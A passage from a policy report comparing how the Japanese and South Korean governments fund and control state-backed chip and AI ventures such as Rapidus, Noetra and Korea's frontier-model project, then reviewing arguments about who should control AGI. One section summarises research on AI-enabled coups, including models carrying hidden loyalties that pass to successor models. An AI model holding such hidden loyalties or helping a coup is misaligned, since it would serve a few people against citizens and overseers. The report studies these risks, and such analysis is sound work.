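Rapidus also has influence over the government, which by fiscal 2027 will have spent so much on the company that ministers would find it embarrassing to let it close. In April 2026, METI said that Rapidus was talking to more than 60 possible customers and had given rough price estimates to about ten of them. None had made a firm commitment when the council reported. If customers don't come, managers can ask for more money and expect to get it, as Hanbo and Daewoo did from Korean lenders. The council's chairman, Yoshinobu Tsutsui, also heads Keidanren, the main lobby group for big business. This shows close ties between government and big business, but it doesn't show that Keidanren controlled the decision. The firms that checked the plan for METI included the Japanese arm of Arthur D. Little, the consultancy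 that had recommended Hyundai's takeover of LG's chip business in 1998.

### Noetra: a private company with a public model

Noetra is the Japanese government's largest attempt to have its own AI model. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda founded the company, and each took a stake of more than 10%, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*. When it began full-scale work on July 16, 2026, Noetra had 44 investors, including Toshiba and a number of carmakers, steelmakers, banks and robot manufacturers.

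METI chose Noetra on June 30, together with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* puts total support at about 1 trillion yen, or $6.2 billion, over five years. The ministry will provide 387.3 billion yen of this in fiscal 2026, and later payments depend on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*).

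The state has no known shares in Noetra. None of the 42 investors it has named is a ministry or state agency, and there is no sign of a golden share or a government seat on the board. By the test used for Rapidus, Noetra is the more independent company.

But the state will own the main model that Noetra makes. Japanese law normally lets a company keep the patents and other rights from government-funded research. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), the METI agency that runs the project, has set that rule aside here. Its call for bids, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), provides for NEDO to hold the model's intellectual property. The stated reason is that the model should serve as infrastructure for many Japanese companies and not become one company's monopoly. AIST's side of the project, which is more exploratory, follows the normal rule.

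The state owns shares in Rapidus, while at Noetra it owns the product, an AI model. State ownership of the model makes it harder for the companies to capture the project, because SoftBank cannot take the model away and charge its competitors for it. It also means Noetra could not withhold the model from the government if the company objected to how officials used it.

NEDO also has considerable control over the work. A board organised by METI helps to set the targets, which officials revise every year. A committee of outside experts tests the model annually, and its assessment decides whether the project continues, according to NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*. NEDO can also cut the budget or stop the research if government policy changes, and the first contract runs only until March 2028. NEDO may ask the companies it supervises to lend it staff, who could then work in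 its offices. Like the retired Japanese officials who used to move into industry, these employees would bring both useful knowledge and divided loyalty.

### Who may use the model

Noetra plans to release its first model, which will reason and follow instructions in Japanese, in fiscal 2026. It plans to add a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028 and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. According to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, companies in Japan will receive the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while the project is still running. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports that access will follow the revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. METI used the same law against Toshiba's foreign shareholders, but here it serves its more usual purpose of keeping technology from foreign rivals.

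Giving the weights to many companies is probably the best safeguard in the arrangement. Once hundreds of firms have copies on their own computers, a minister cannot easily withdraw the model from one that has displeased the government, and no single company can withdraw it either. But the safeguard applies only to versions that NEDO has released. A government that wanted an advantage could keep back the newest version, or run the model with far more computing power than anyone else.

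In describing who the model is for, NEDO's basic plan concentrates on Japanese developers and manufacturers. It contains no rules on how the government itself, including the police, the armed forces and the tax authorities, may use the model. This may be because the project's purpose is industrial, and Japan has other laws on policing and privacy. But if the state owns the rights to a model, the state's use of it is easiest to limit by contract, and the companies will have less bargaining power once the model exists.

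The focus on robots makes the project more relevant to AGI, because ordinary language models cannot replace the people who guard buildings or make arrests. Noetra's models are meant to help machines act in the physical world, and the government wants 10 million AI robots working in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Those robots are for factories, care homes and similar places, and nobody has proposed using them for policing. Control over such a model could one day reduce a government's need for obedient people, but that is a distant inference.

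Noetra is also far from the frontier. Its five-year budget is less than leading American developers spend in one year. For now, whoever controls Noetra would control a useful industrial model, not AGI. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who came from SoftBank, calls the venture a last chance for Japan, according to The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*.

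### Chips from Nvidia

Noetra plans to train its later models on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Construction should start in April 2027, and the machines should be running by June 2028. The site is in Sakai, near Osaka, and the government will pay for the chips, according to 台灣產經新聞網.

It isn't clear who will own Noetra's computers and model. NEDO normally keeps ownership of expensive equipment that companies buy with its research contracts, which probably explains why the state already owns assets at Rapidus's factory. If the same rule applies to Noetra, the state will own the computers and the model, and the company will mostly consist of engineers. Many of them are on loan from SoftBank, AIST and the AI company Preferred Networks, and can go back to their employers. The state would need the engineers' cooperation and might not get it, as with the officers who hesitated in Seoul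 in 2024.

NEDO justifies the project partly by the risk of depending on foreign models, whose developers follow their own business strategies and their own governments' rules. That risk was visible on June 30, the day METI chose Noetra. News On Japan reported that the American company Anthropic had announced that day that the US Commerce Department had lifted export controls on its model Claude Fable 5, so it could offer the model again. But buying 27,500 American processors replaces dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign chips. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the market analyst Shinya Kato, argues that Japan has handed control over computing to Nvidia while trying to keep ownership of its industrial data and models. A future American government could restrict spare parts, software or the next generation of chips, and neither METI nor Noetra could do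 much about it.

Kato worries more about the 44 shareholders than about the state. Each has valuable factory data that it would rather not share with competitors, and each may want a model that suits its own products. He asks who really controls the project. SoftBank is the obvious candidate because the chief executive comes from there, but three other companies also own more than 10% each, and any of the 44 can withhold its data. It seems that no ministry could force them to hand it over by order.

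### A company under direct command

The telecoms companies China Telecom and China Unicom compete with each other, and both have had private investors and foreign stock-market listings. In August 2015 the Chinese authorities made their chairmen swap jobs. Shareholders did not choose either man, and neither company could refuse. The Communist Party's personnel department decides who runs China's most important state companies, as it does for provinces and ministries.

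| Question | Rapidus | Noetra | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state choose or remove the firm's leaders? | It can veto directors now, and could choose them all in an emergency. | No, as far as is known. | Yes, as in 2015. |
| Can it cut off money, licences or chips? | Yes, every year. | Yes, every year. | Yes. |
| Can the firm refuse and survive? | Not until it has customers. | Probably not, but its shareholders could. | No. |
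| Can the firm buy policy? | There is no evidence of it, but failure would embarrass ministers. | There is no evidence of it, but its owners include some of Japan's largest companies. | Managers can lobby, but the party can dismiss them. |
| Can a court, legislature, press or electorate undo the arrangement? | Yes, the Diet votes on the money. | Yes, the Diet votes on the money. | No independent body can. |

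Rapidus is closer to the Chinese case than METI's talk of private leadership suggests, but only on the second and third questions. Its managers cannot expect to be paid if they defy the ministry. They can still resign and work elsewhere, sue, or complain to a newspaper, and the companies that own Rapidus earn their money from other businesses. Noetra's owners are freer still, because losing their investment in it would barely affect companies like Sony or Honda.

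The Diet is the main outside check on both companies, but it knows much less about them than the ministry does. METI is supposed to report on Rapidus to an expert committee at least every three months, but the council also told officials to handle what they learn with great care because it includes business secrets. The progress report that METI published in April 2026 was two slides long. Rapidus hopes to list its shares in about fiscal 2031. It would then have to publish proper accounts and answer to outside shareholders like those who exposed METI's part in the Toshiba vote.

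## Korea's state-backed AI programmes, 2025 and 2026

South Korea's government first made companies compete for publicly supplied chips, and planned to buy shares in an AI developer only in 2026. Japan's government, by contrast, picked one chipmaker and one AI company and pays for much of their work. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025 after Yoon's removal, wants Korea to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China. His government has run a contest between model developers, taken a minority stake in a computing company led by Samsung, set up a 150 trillion won investment fund and budgeted about 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model.

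### A contest for chips

The science ministry launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products. The aim was a Korean model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Teams would compete in rounds, and after each round the ministry would drop the weakest and give more chips to the rest.

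In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research (the LG group's laboratory), the mobile operator SK Telecom, Naver's cloud business, the AI subsidiary of the games company NC, and the start-up Upstage. Kakao and KT also applied but were not chosen.

The prize was mostly computing power. The government rented Nvidia processors and lent them to the teams. Many of the processors came from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were also contestants. By the second half of 2026 each remaining team could expect about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. LG could probably have paid for that many itself, but a start-up such as Upstage would have struggled to.

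In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, although it had planned to drop only one team. Naver's model included a component from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry decided that this broke its rule requiring teams to build their own models. Outsiders had found the component by comparing the published weights of the two models. Around the same time, the head of another start-up accused Upstage of copying a Chinese model, then apologised after Upstage opened its training records to outside experts. Publishing the weights allowed people with no official role to check the models, which is rare in partnerships between the Korean state and companies.

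The ministry then offered a vacant place to newcomers. Naver and Kakao said they would not apply, and the start-up Motif Technologies took the place. Naver lost access to the public chips but kept developing its own models, and it is a partner in the government's computing centre.

### How the ministry scored the models

On August 18, 2026, the ministry dropped Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The evaluation gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for users' ratings (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). On average, the four teams earned 22.5 of the benchmark points (56%) and 28.8 of the expert review points (82%), though the two scales may not be comparable.

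The ministry also cited the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. All four Korean models scored above 31. Motif's model scored 47, which made it tenth in the world and the best from any country other than the United States and China. American companies have released stronger models since August, so the gap between Korean and American models has probably not closed.

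Even the contest's target was hard to reach, because the ministry compared the teams with the best models of the previous six months. The teams had to improve as fast as the leaders just to keep the gap from widening. At a briefing in October, the second vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that matching American companies with their vast capital was not realistic and called the 95% standard vague, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

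### Why Motif lost

Ryu praised Motif's technology but said that its model had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and how widely people could apply it. The ministry did not publish the rankings, but said that a different team had led each part and that the gap between the best and worst teams was 4 points for benchmarks, 2.4 for experts and 5 for users. A team that won the benchmarks by the full 4 points could still have lost as many as 7.4 points on the other two parts, so Motif's removal is arithmetically possible without any manipulation.

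The ministry wanted models that Korean companies would use, and a high test score is little help to a factory that cannot run the model cheaply. It praised SK Telecom's model for its large-scale commercial use and Upstage's for its place in the internet portal Daum. But judging usability this way favours companies that already have customers. Motif had joined the contest only in February and had neither a phone network nor a portal.

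This resembles what Yang and Yun found in Korean chip policy, where each government worked through the chaebol because they could show results quickly. Upstage is an exception, a start-up that survived both rounds. Officials did not defend their scoring very firmly. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". The ministry allowed time for objections, but the same three teams went on to the third round. Ryu later admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies that lost.

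### Did old employers get special treatment?

Bae ran LG AI Research until President Lee appointed him in 2025. Ha Jung-woo, the president's first senior secretary for AI, came from Naver. Personal ties do not seem to have decided the contest, because the ministry dropped Naver in the first round, although LG has survived every round.

Naver's removal is good evidence against the simplest kind of favouritism, because officials enforced a strict rule against the company even though one of its former employees worked in the president's office. LG's success is harder to judge. It scored highest in all three parts of the first evaluation, including the benchmarks, which a minister could not easily influence. In the second evaluation no team led more than one part, but experts rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management.

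Schoenherr needed data on 630 companies to show that university ties affected public contracts. The AI contest has had six teams, far too few for a similar test. The evidence is consistent with a fair contest but cannot rule out a small advantage for a team whose former head runs the ministry.

### Who may use the models

Unlike Noetra, the companies in the contest publish their models under their own names and choose their own licences. For the first-round models, SK Telecom used Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone run, change or sell the software. Upstage used a modified version that requires anyone releasing a derived model to credit Upstage's Solar. LG wrote a separate licence for its model, K-EXAONE. The licence for LG's earlier EXAONE 4.0 allowed only research and teaching unless the user got permission.

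These licences affect who can deny others the use of a model. As with Noetra's weights, downloaded copies are hard to take back, so ministries could keep using SK Telecom's model after a dispute with the company, and so could the government's critics. A developer that writes its own licence has more control over commercial users, and any developer can keep its next model private.

The government will also pay for chatbots and AI agents that use Korean models, through its "AI for Everyone" programme. The programme will have a budget of 250 billion won for 2027 and enough capacity for ten million users a day, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. In August the ministry chose three groups, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to run the services. Kakao and KT were chosen even though they had failed to get into the model contest.

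A government that pays for a chatbot used by millions could ask its supplier to change the answers. This would take far fewer people than censorship under the military's 2023 martial law handbook, which would have needed teams of readers. The risk is inferred, and no official is known to have made such a request. Using three suppliers gives some protection, because the other two could expose one that complied.

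### The National AI Computing Center

Companies refused the government more clearly over the National AI Computing Center, a data centre that the ministry wants for research, public services and testing Korean AI chips. Under the first design, public bodies would have owned 51% of a special purpose company (one set up for a single project) and private partners the rest. Two rounds of bidding in spring 2025 produced no viable bidder. Companies disliked the public majority and a clause that would have let the public side make them buy back its shares.

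The companies had refused by not bidding, and none is known to have suffered for it. Chun's government could have used the banks to pressure them into bidding. The ministry instead dropped the buyback clause and opened a new competition on September 8, 2025, with a public share below 30%. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, was the only bidder when the competition closed on October 21, according to iNews24's *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화* (2026).

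The government, its Public Growth Fund and the consortium set up the joint company, the Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), in June 2026, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*. The consortium includes Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT, Samsung Electronics and the construction and trading company Samsung C&T. Building began on August 3 at Haenam, on the south-west coast. The plan is to install 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028, at a total cost of 2.5 trillion won, according to 박 (2026), in *'AI 고속도로' 깐다…삼성SDS 주도 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 착공*. Some computing power will be available from 2027 in Samsung SDS's own data centre.

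KOACC's first chief executive is Ahn Jeong-tae, who was Samsung SDS's chief financial officer until 2025 (장, 2026, *국가AI컴퓨팅센터, 닻 올렸다…초대 대표에 삼성SDS 재무통 안정태 선임*). The public side reportedly holds 29%, Samsung SDS 30% and the other partners 41%. If every shareholder votes, those figures give the following results.

| Who votes together | Share of votes | Ordinary resolutions | Special resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
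| Public side alone | 29% | Cannot pass | Can neither pass nor block |
| Samsung SDS alone | 30% | Cannot pass | Can neither pass nor block |
| Public side and Samsung SDS | 59% | Can pass | Can block |
| Public side and other partners | 70% | Can pass | Can pass |
| Samsung SDS and other partners | 71% | Can pass | Can pass |

The public side holds 29% of the shares, and blocking a special resolution takes more than a third of the votes cast. It could block one only if less than 87% of the shares were voted, which is unlikely in a company with about ten shareholders. Unless the shareholders have agreed otherwise, the private partners could therefore merge the company, sell its business or change its articles of association against the government's wishes.

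The 41% is split among several shareholders, including two more Samsung companies. If those two own more than about 3.4% between them, the Samsung group can block special resolutions and the government cannot. The consortium also includes the combined city of Jeonnam and Gwangju. If the city's stake is large enough, it could give the public shareholders a veto, but the city wants jobs in Haenam and won't necessarily vote with the ministry in Seoul.

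A shareholders' agreement normally protects a minority shareholder, and can reserve board seats for it or list decisions that need its consent. Korea has published no such agreement for KOACC. The public side may have strong rights, but outsiders can't tell, and Korean legislators would have to ask. Japan's industry ministry published its conditions for Rapidus, including what its golden share covers, so Japanese legislators can check what their government may veto.

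Whoever allocates the centre's chips will also have influence over other AI developers. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are not on the published list of partners, so they may have to rent computing power from a company that their rivals own. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to publish its allocation rules early and reserve some chips for small companies and universities (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Such rules would limit favouritism by the government or Samsung more reliably than a few more percentage points of the votes would.

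### The American order of June 2026

Until 2026, the case for sovereign AI rested largely on industrial policy and on how well foreign models handled Korean. In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the US legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

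The order gave supporters of Korean models their best example. A Korean bank or ministry that relied on the withdrawn models lost access to them for nearly three weeks because of a decision in Washington that it had no vote in and no obvious way to appeal. Taiwan has the same problem with American rules on TSMC. Even an American company with a strong product and plenty of money could not refuse its government's order, so a foreign customer can't rely on the company's promises.

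Seoul's plan for a frontier model seems to predate the order, which probably strengthened an argument that officials were already making. An opposition legislator, Park Jeong-ha, said that the ministry had sent its draft budget to the finance authorities on May 29, two weeks before the order, and Park's questions implied that the draft already included the project. In the autumn Ryu and Bae defended the plan mainly by pointing to Mythos and cyberattacks. Bae wrote in September that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without "could become far wider than it is today".

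A Korean model would only partly reduce the country's dependence on the United States. The government plans to train it on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, which are also subject to American export controls. As with Noetra in Japan, Washington could not withdraw the finished model, but it could make the next one much harder to train by restricting chip exports.

Korea could also guard against losing access to foreign models more cheaply by downloading a strong Chinese open-weight model and keeping a copy, which neither Beijing nor Washington could take back. Building a Korean model would give the country engineers who can train the next one, and more confidence about what the developers put into the model. Whether that is worth 4.7 trillion won depends on how likely it is that both American and Chinese companies will stop sharing their best models.

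### State shares in a frontier model

The frontier project is much larger than the contest. The ministry plans to spend 3.85 trillion won on chips, 800 billion on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data and 25 billion on a programme for skilled people. The total is 4.675 trillion won, which officials and newspapers round to either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion. Ryu thinks this money and similar private investment could produce a model close to the best Chinese open models.

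The government plans to take shares in exchange for the money so that the public gets some of the returns, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Bae gave another reason at the National Assembly's audit of the ministry on October 23. The first plan was to give the work to the contest's two finalists, one of which could have been LG, Bae's former employer. Each would have received at least 10,000 chips instead of about 1,000, and the ministry feared accusations of favouring two companies, as 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The ministry therefore switched to an open tender and from grants to shares.

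An open tender makes favouritism harder, but government shareholding does not. It also brings a new risk, because a grant ends when the company has spent it, while the government would keep its votes as a shareholder. Neither of the officials' two reasons concerns the power that shares would give the government over the developer.

The state's voting power would depend on how much private companies invest. If they matched the state's investment, the state would own half and could block any resolution, but could not pass one alone. Park Jeong-ha described a project with 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from companies, which would give the state about 31%, too little to block a special resolution by itself. Non-voting shares or a golden share, as at Rapidus, would change these results.

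The project may take the form of a special purpose company, but Bae said in October that the ministry had not decided. At that point the ministry also had not settled how to choose the developer or structure the investment. The tender is open to single companies, consortia and special purpose companies, according to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), which cites Reuters. The ministry wanted to publish the tender as soon as the Assembly passed the budget, which it did on December 2. The ministry hopes to choose a developer in February 2027 and start work in March.

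Sources disagree about when the model contest will end. Nam's article on the frontier project gives the end of 2026 as the date for choosing the two finalists. 이's report gives mid-February 2027, after a third round that lasts until the end of January. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) also gives February. The ministry originally planned to finish in 2026, so the earlier date probably comes from the old schedule.

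The frontier tender opens before the contestants know who has won the contest, and winning won't automatically give them a place in the frontier project. Finalists may get some advantage in the tender, and each can still have 1,000 chips through 2027 to adapt its model for particular industries. Han Dong-hoon, an independent legislator who once led Yoon's party, rejected the explanation that the AI landscape had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

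Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told The Korea Times that the government should first say what it wants the frontier model to achieve, because next year's frontier will be different. The ministry has said that the project will address national security needs. It therefore raises questions about government use more directly than NEDO's plan for Noetra, which concentrates on Japanese industry. The terms for army, police or intelligence use of the model will matter more to ordinary citizens than how many shares the state holds, and they should be in the contract before the government pays.

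### Who decided?

Park Jeong-ha, of the opposition People Power Party, tried to find out how the project began. On October 6 Bae told the Assembly's science committee that he had proposed it himself and that the ministry had discussed it with the president's office and the finance authorities (서 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). Some of the minutes had not been written up.

On October 23 Bae said that the project was not a presidential order and that the ministry had submitted every official record. Some meetings, however, had no minutes. Finance officials objected to handing over the draft budget because there was no precedent for doing so, so legislators could read the draft but not keep a copy. Park complained that the ministry had not even produced the internal document proposing the project.

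A minister can properly propose a project, and informal meetings are normal at an early stage. But earlier Korean scandals also started in private conversations between officials and companies, and prosecutors could reconstruct those conversations only because somebody had kept a recording or a notebook. Without minutes, nobody can later show whether a company asked for the project or an official had already picked the winner.

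Park also asked whether raising 11 trillion won would put pressure on companies. The sum is about 140 times what companies gave to the two foundations that led to Park Geun-hye's downfall. Investors in the frontier project would be responding to a public tender and, unlike the foundations' donors, would get shares. But a chairman who gets a call from an official about a national project may not feel free to refuse. The computing centre's first tender is the best evidence that large companies now refuse such requests.

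### What the Assembly changed

Most of the money for frontier AI comes from a new Future Response Fund, which can lend and buy shares as well as give grants. The boom in memory chips has brought in far more tax than usual, and the government put 162.3 trillion won of extra revenue into the fund, according to 김 (2026), in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*.

The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The main parties agreed to cut the fund's planned spending by about 14%, from 45.4 to 39 trillion won. They also reduced the share of the fund's spending plans that the government may change on its own from 30% to 20% (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). Twenty percent of 39 trillion won is 7.8 trillion, more than the whole frontier project's budget.

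Legislators did not cut the frontier project. ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (2026) lists 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent in the final budget, and the science ministry's AI spending stayed at 9.4 trillion won, about 85% more than in 2026. The floor leader of the Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller party, complained that disputed items had gone to a small group that kept no transcript and that the leaders of the two big parties had settled the rest in private.

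The Assembly therefore limited the government's freedom to move the money but did little to make the project's origins or terms public. It is also a weaker check than it was under Yoon, because the Democratic Party, which used its majority to end martial law, now holds the presidency as well. Opposition legislators can ask for documents in committee, but they cannot withhold the money without votes from the president's own party.

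### The Public Growth Fund

The government also finances AI companies through the Public Growth Fund, which it launched in late 2025 with a mix of state and private money. The fund plans to invest 150 trillion won in AI, batteries, biotechnology and other industries over five years. It had provided more than 8 trillion won in investment and other support to AI-related companies by November 2026 and plans more than 10 trillion for 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). That is over twice the budget for the frontier project. The fund also had to approve the public investment in the computing centre.

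The Financial Services Commission oversees the fund and also regulates Korea's banks and insurers. Its chairman told a meeting in December that finance and AI could help each other grow. A bank may find it hard to refuse when its regulator asks it to join such a fund, although private investors also have commercial reasons to back AI companies. The arrangement is a little like Park Chung-hee's directed credit, but large companies no longer depend on state lending, and a start-up that the fund rejects can look for foreign investors.

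The fund matters most to young companies. The same government can judge a start-up in the contest, lend it chips, buy shares in it through the fund and buy its chatbot for the public. None of these alone would let an official command the company, but a start-up that depends on all four has little room to refuse the government's requests, even if the state owns few of its shares and the president never contacts it.

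### The five questions in Korea

| Question | Contest teams | Computing centre company | Frontier project, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state choose or remove the firm's leaders? | No, not through the contest. | Not with 29% alone, though the shareholders' agreement may add rights. | It depends on votes that the ministry has not settled. |
| Can it cut off money, licences or chips? | Yes, after each round. | Partly. It can withhold support and public contracts. | Yes, as the main buyer of chips. |
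| Can the firm refuse and survive? | LG and SK Telecom can. Upstage would find it harder. | Its owners can, as they did in 2025. | Probably its owners, but not the venture. |
| Can the firm buy policy? | There is no evidence of it, but the minister came from LG. | Companies got better terms by staying away. | There is no evidence of it so far. |
| Can a court, legislature, press or electorate undo the arrangement? | The Assembly can stop the money, and outsiders can inspect the weights. | The Assembly can ask, but the agreement is not public. | The Assembly can stop future money, but has few records. |

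In these programmes the Korean government has less formal power over companies than the Japanese government has over Rapidus. This is partly because Samsung, SK and LG have profitable businesses and can wait for better terms, while Rapidus cannot. Korea's ministry reduced its share of the computing centre from a planned majority to less than a third after the companies refused its first offer.

The chip boom has made the government richer but also more dependent on chipmakers. Samsung and SK hynix make much of the memory that AI processors need, and taxes from the boom finance the fund that will buy shares in the frontier developer. If either group joins the winning consortium, the state would be investing alongside a company whose taxes helped pay for its stake. That would not be capture, but a minister who wanted to confront the company would have to consider the effect on next year's tax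 revenue.

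## Arguments about state and company control of AGI, applied to the three countries

Most writing about who should control AGI focuses on American companies and the US government. None of the works below examines South Korea, Taiwan or Japan at length, although one uses Japan's post-war industry as an example. The applications to the three countries in this section are therefore inferences.

### Coups that need few people

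In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could take over a state by using advanced AI to replace people who might refuse to take part.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about three things. AI systems might be openly loyal to one person, such as a president or a chief executive, and carry out that person's orders, lawful or not. Somebody might build a hidden loyalty into AI that seems to serve a ministry or an army, and because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, that loyalty could pass from one model to the next. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The paper recommends training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the strongest systems.

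Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in December 2024 failed partly because officers hesitated. Without robots, AI could not have replaced the people he needed to physically hold a building. It would have helped him much more with planning, arrest lists and censorship.

### Too much state power or too little

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AGI could damage free societies in two opposite ways. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. AGI might produce a state that can watch everyone and needs nobody's consent, or private groups might get powerful AI faster than the government does, leaving the state unable to enforce its laws.

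Some freedom exists only because enforcement is expensive. Tesla's driving software learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police rarely punish drivers for this, but in 2022 the American road safety agency had Tesla recall the software. Bullock and colleagues expect AI that watches every camera to make such strict enforcement normal. They also worry that ministries will move decisions from many officials to one central system, concentrating power in the few people who control it. Courts can't punish an AI as they punish officials, so replacing officials with AI would also remove the fear of prison that may have made Korean officers hesitate.

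They also cite research suggesting that factory employment makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Korea fits this fairly well, since huge strikes followed the protests of 1987 and LG's chip workers could shut two factories in 1999. If state-backed robots replaced factory workers, the workers would lose some of that power.

The corridor is harder to apply to a chaebol, because Samsung can be on society's side, as when it declines to bid for a ministry's data centre, or on the state's side, as when it runs one. A deal between a president and a chairman can shut everybody else out without making the state stronger. The theory describes state command and the collapse of state authority well, but it covers collusion much less, and collusion was harder for Korea's checks to catch.

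### Governments or shareholders

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives reasons to want government control in one scenario, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI gains an overwhelming lead and becomes something like a world government. Whoever governs the project decides what rules its AI follows. In a company, that is the chief executive, or else the board and the largest shareholders. Democracy, unlike company law, was designed to restrain rulers, and Forethought calls it the best approach to political power that anyone has tried.

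It favours a coalition of democracies over a single government, because the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian. The coalition would not include every country. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while extending that to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that nobody could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years.

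Forethought does not claim that government control is better overall. This argument for it is much weaker if AI progress is slower or rivals catch up quickly.

Japan and South Korea would be obvious members of such a coalition. Forethought notes that a coalition could include the whole semiconductor supply chain, which would be hard to do without TSMC, Korean memory and Japanese chip materials. Taiwan's place is less certain, because few governments recognise it as a state and China would object. The three governments could ask for votes in return for chips. But each seat would go to whoever held office, so South Korea's would have gone to Yoon in 2024. South Korean legislators already struggle to get the minutes of their own ministry's meetings, and would find it even harder to follow what their president agreed with several foreign governments.

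The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to leave AGI to companies, in a model he calls open global investment. People and governments around the world could buy shares in the AGI company, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the company. The company could spread its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom thinks that existing property rights are more dependable than an institution invented in a hurry, and that powerful foreign shareholders would defend those rights.

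Bostrom supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If a nationalised project belongs equally to all citizens of one country and only to them, its Gini coefficient is 1 minus that country's share of the world's population, or about 0.96 for the United States. Bostrom puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which would make it more equal than a nationalised US project. By the same formula, a nationalised project would score about 0.985 in Japan, 0.994 in South Korea and 0.997 in Taiwan.

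These figures show who gets the profits but give little information about who can stop an abuse. A Korean without any shares can vote against a president or march outside the Assembly, while someone with ten shares in a foreign AI company can do almost nothing about its chief executive. Bostrom's model is useful as a check because of the large foreign owners. Foreign shareholders exposed METI's part in the Toshiba vote when Japanese legislators had not. But METI had also used an investment law to pressure one of those shareholders, so owners still need courts and officials who will protect them.

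TSMC is the closest of the companies in the three countries to Bostrom's model, because most of its owners are foreign. Rapidus and Noetra are much further from it. Japan designed the golden share at Rapidus partly to prevent foreign control of the company.

### Control without ownership

A government can have some control over AI companies without fully owning them. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, writing about the United States in 2024, used the term "soft nationalization" for gradual control through contracts, security rules, limits on what a company may release and sometimes equity. They thought this more likely than an outright takeover.

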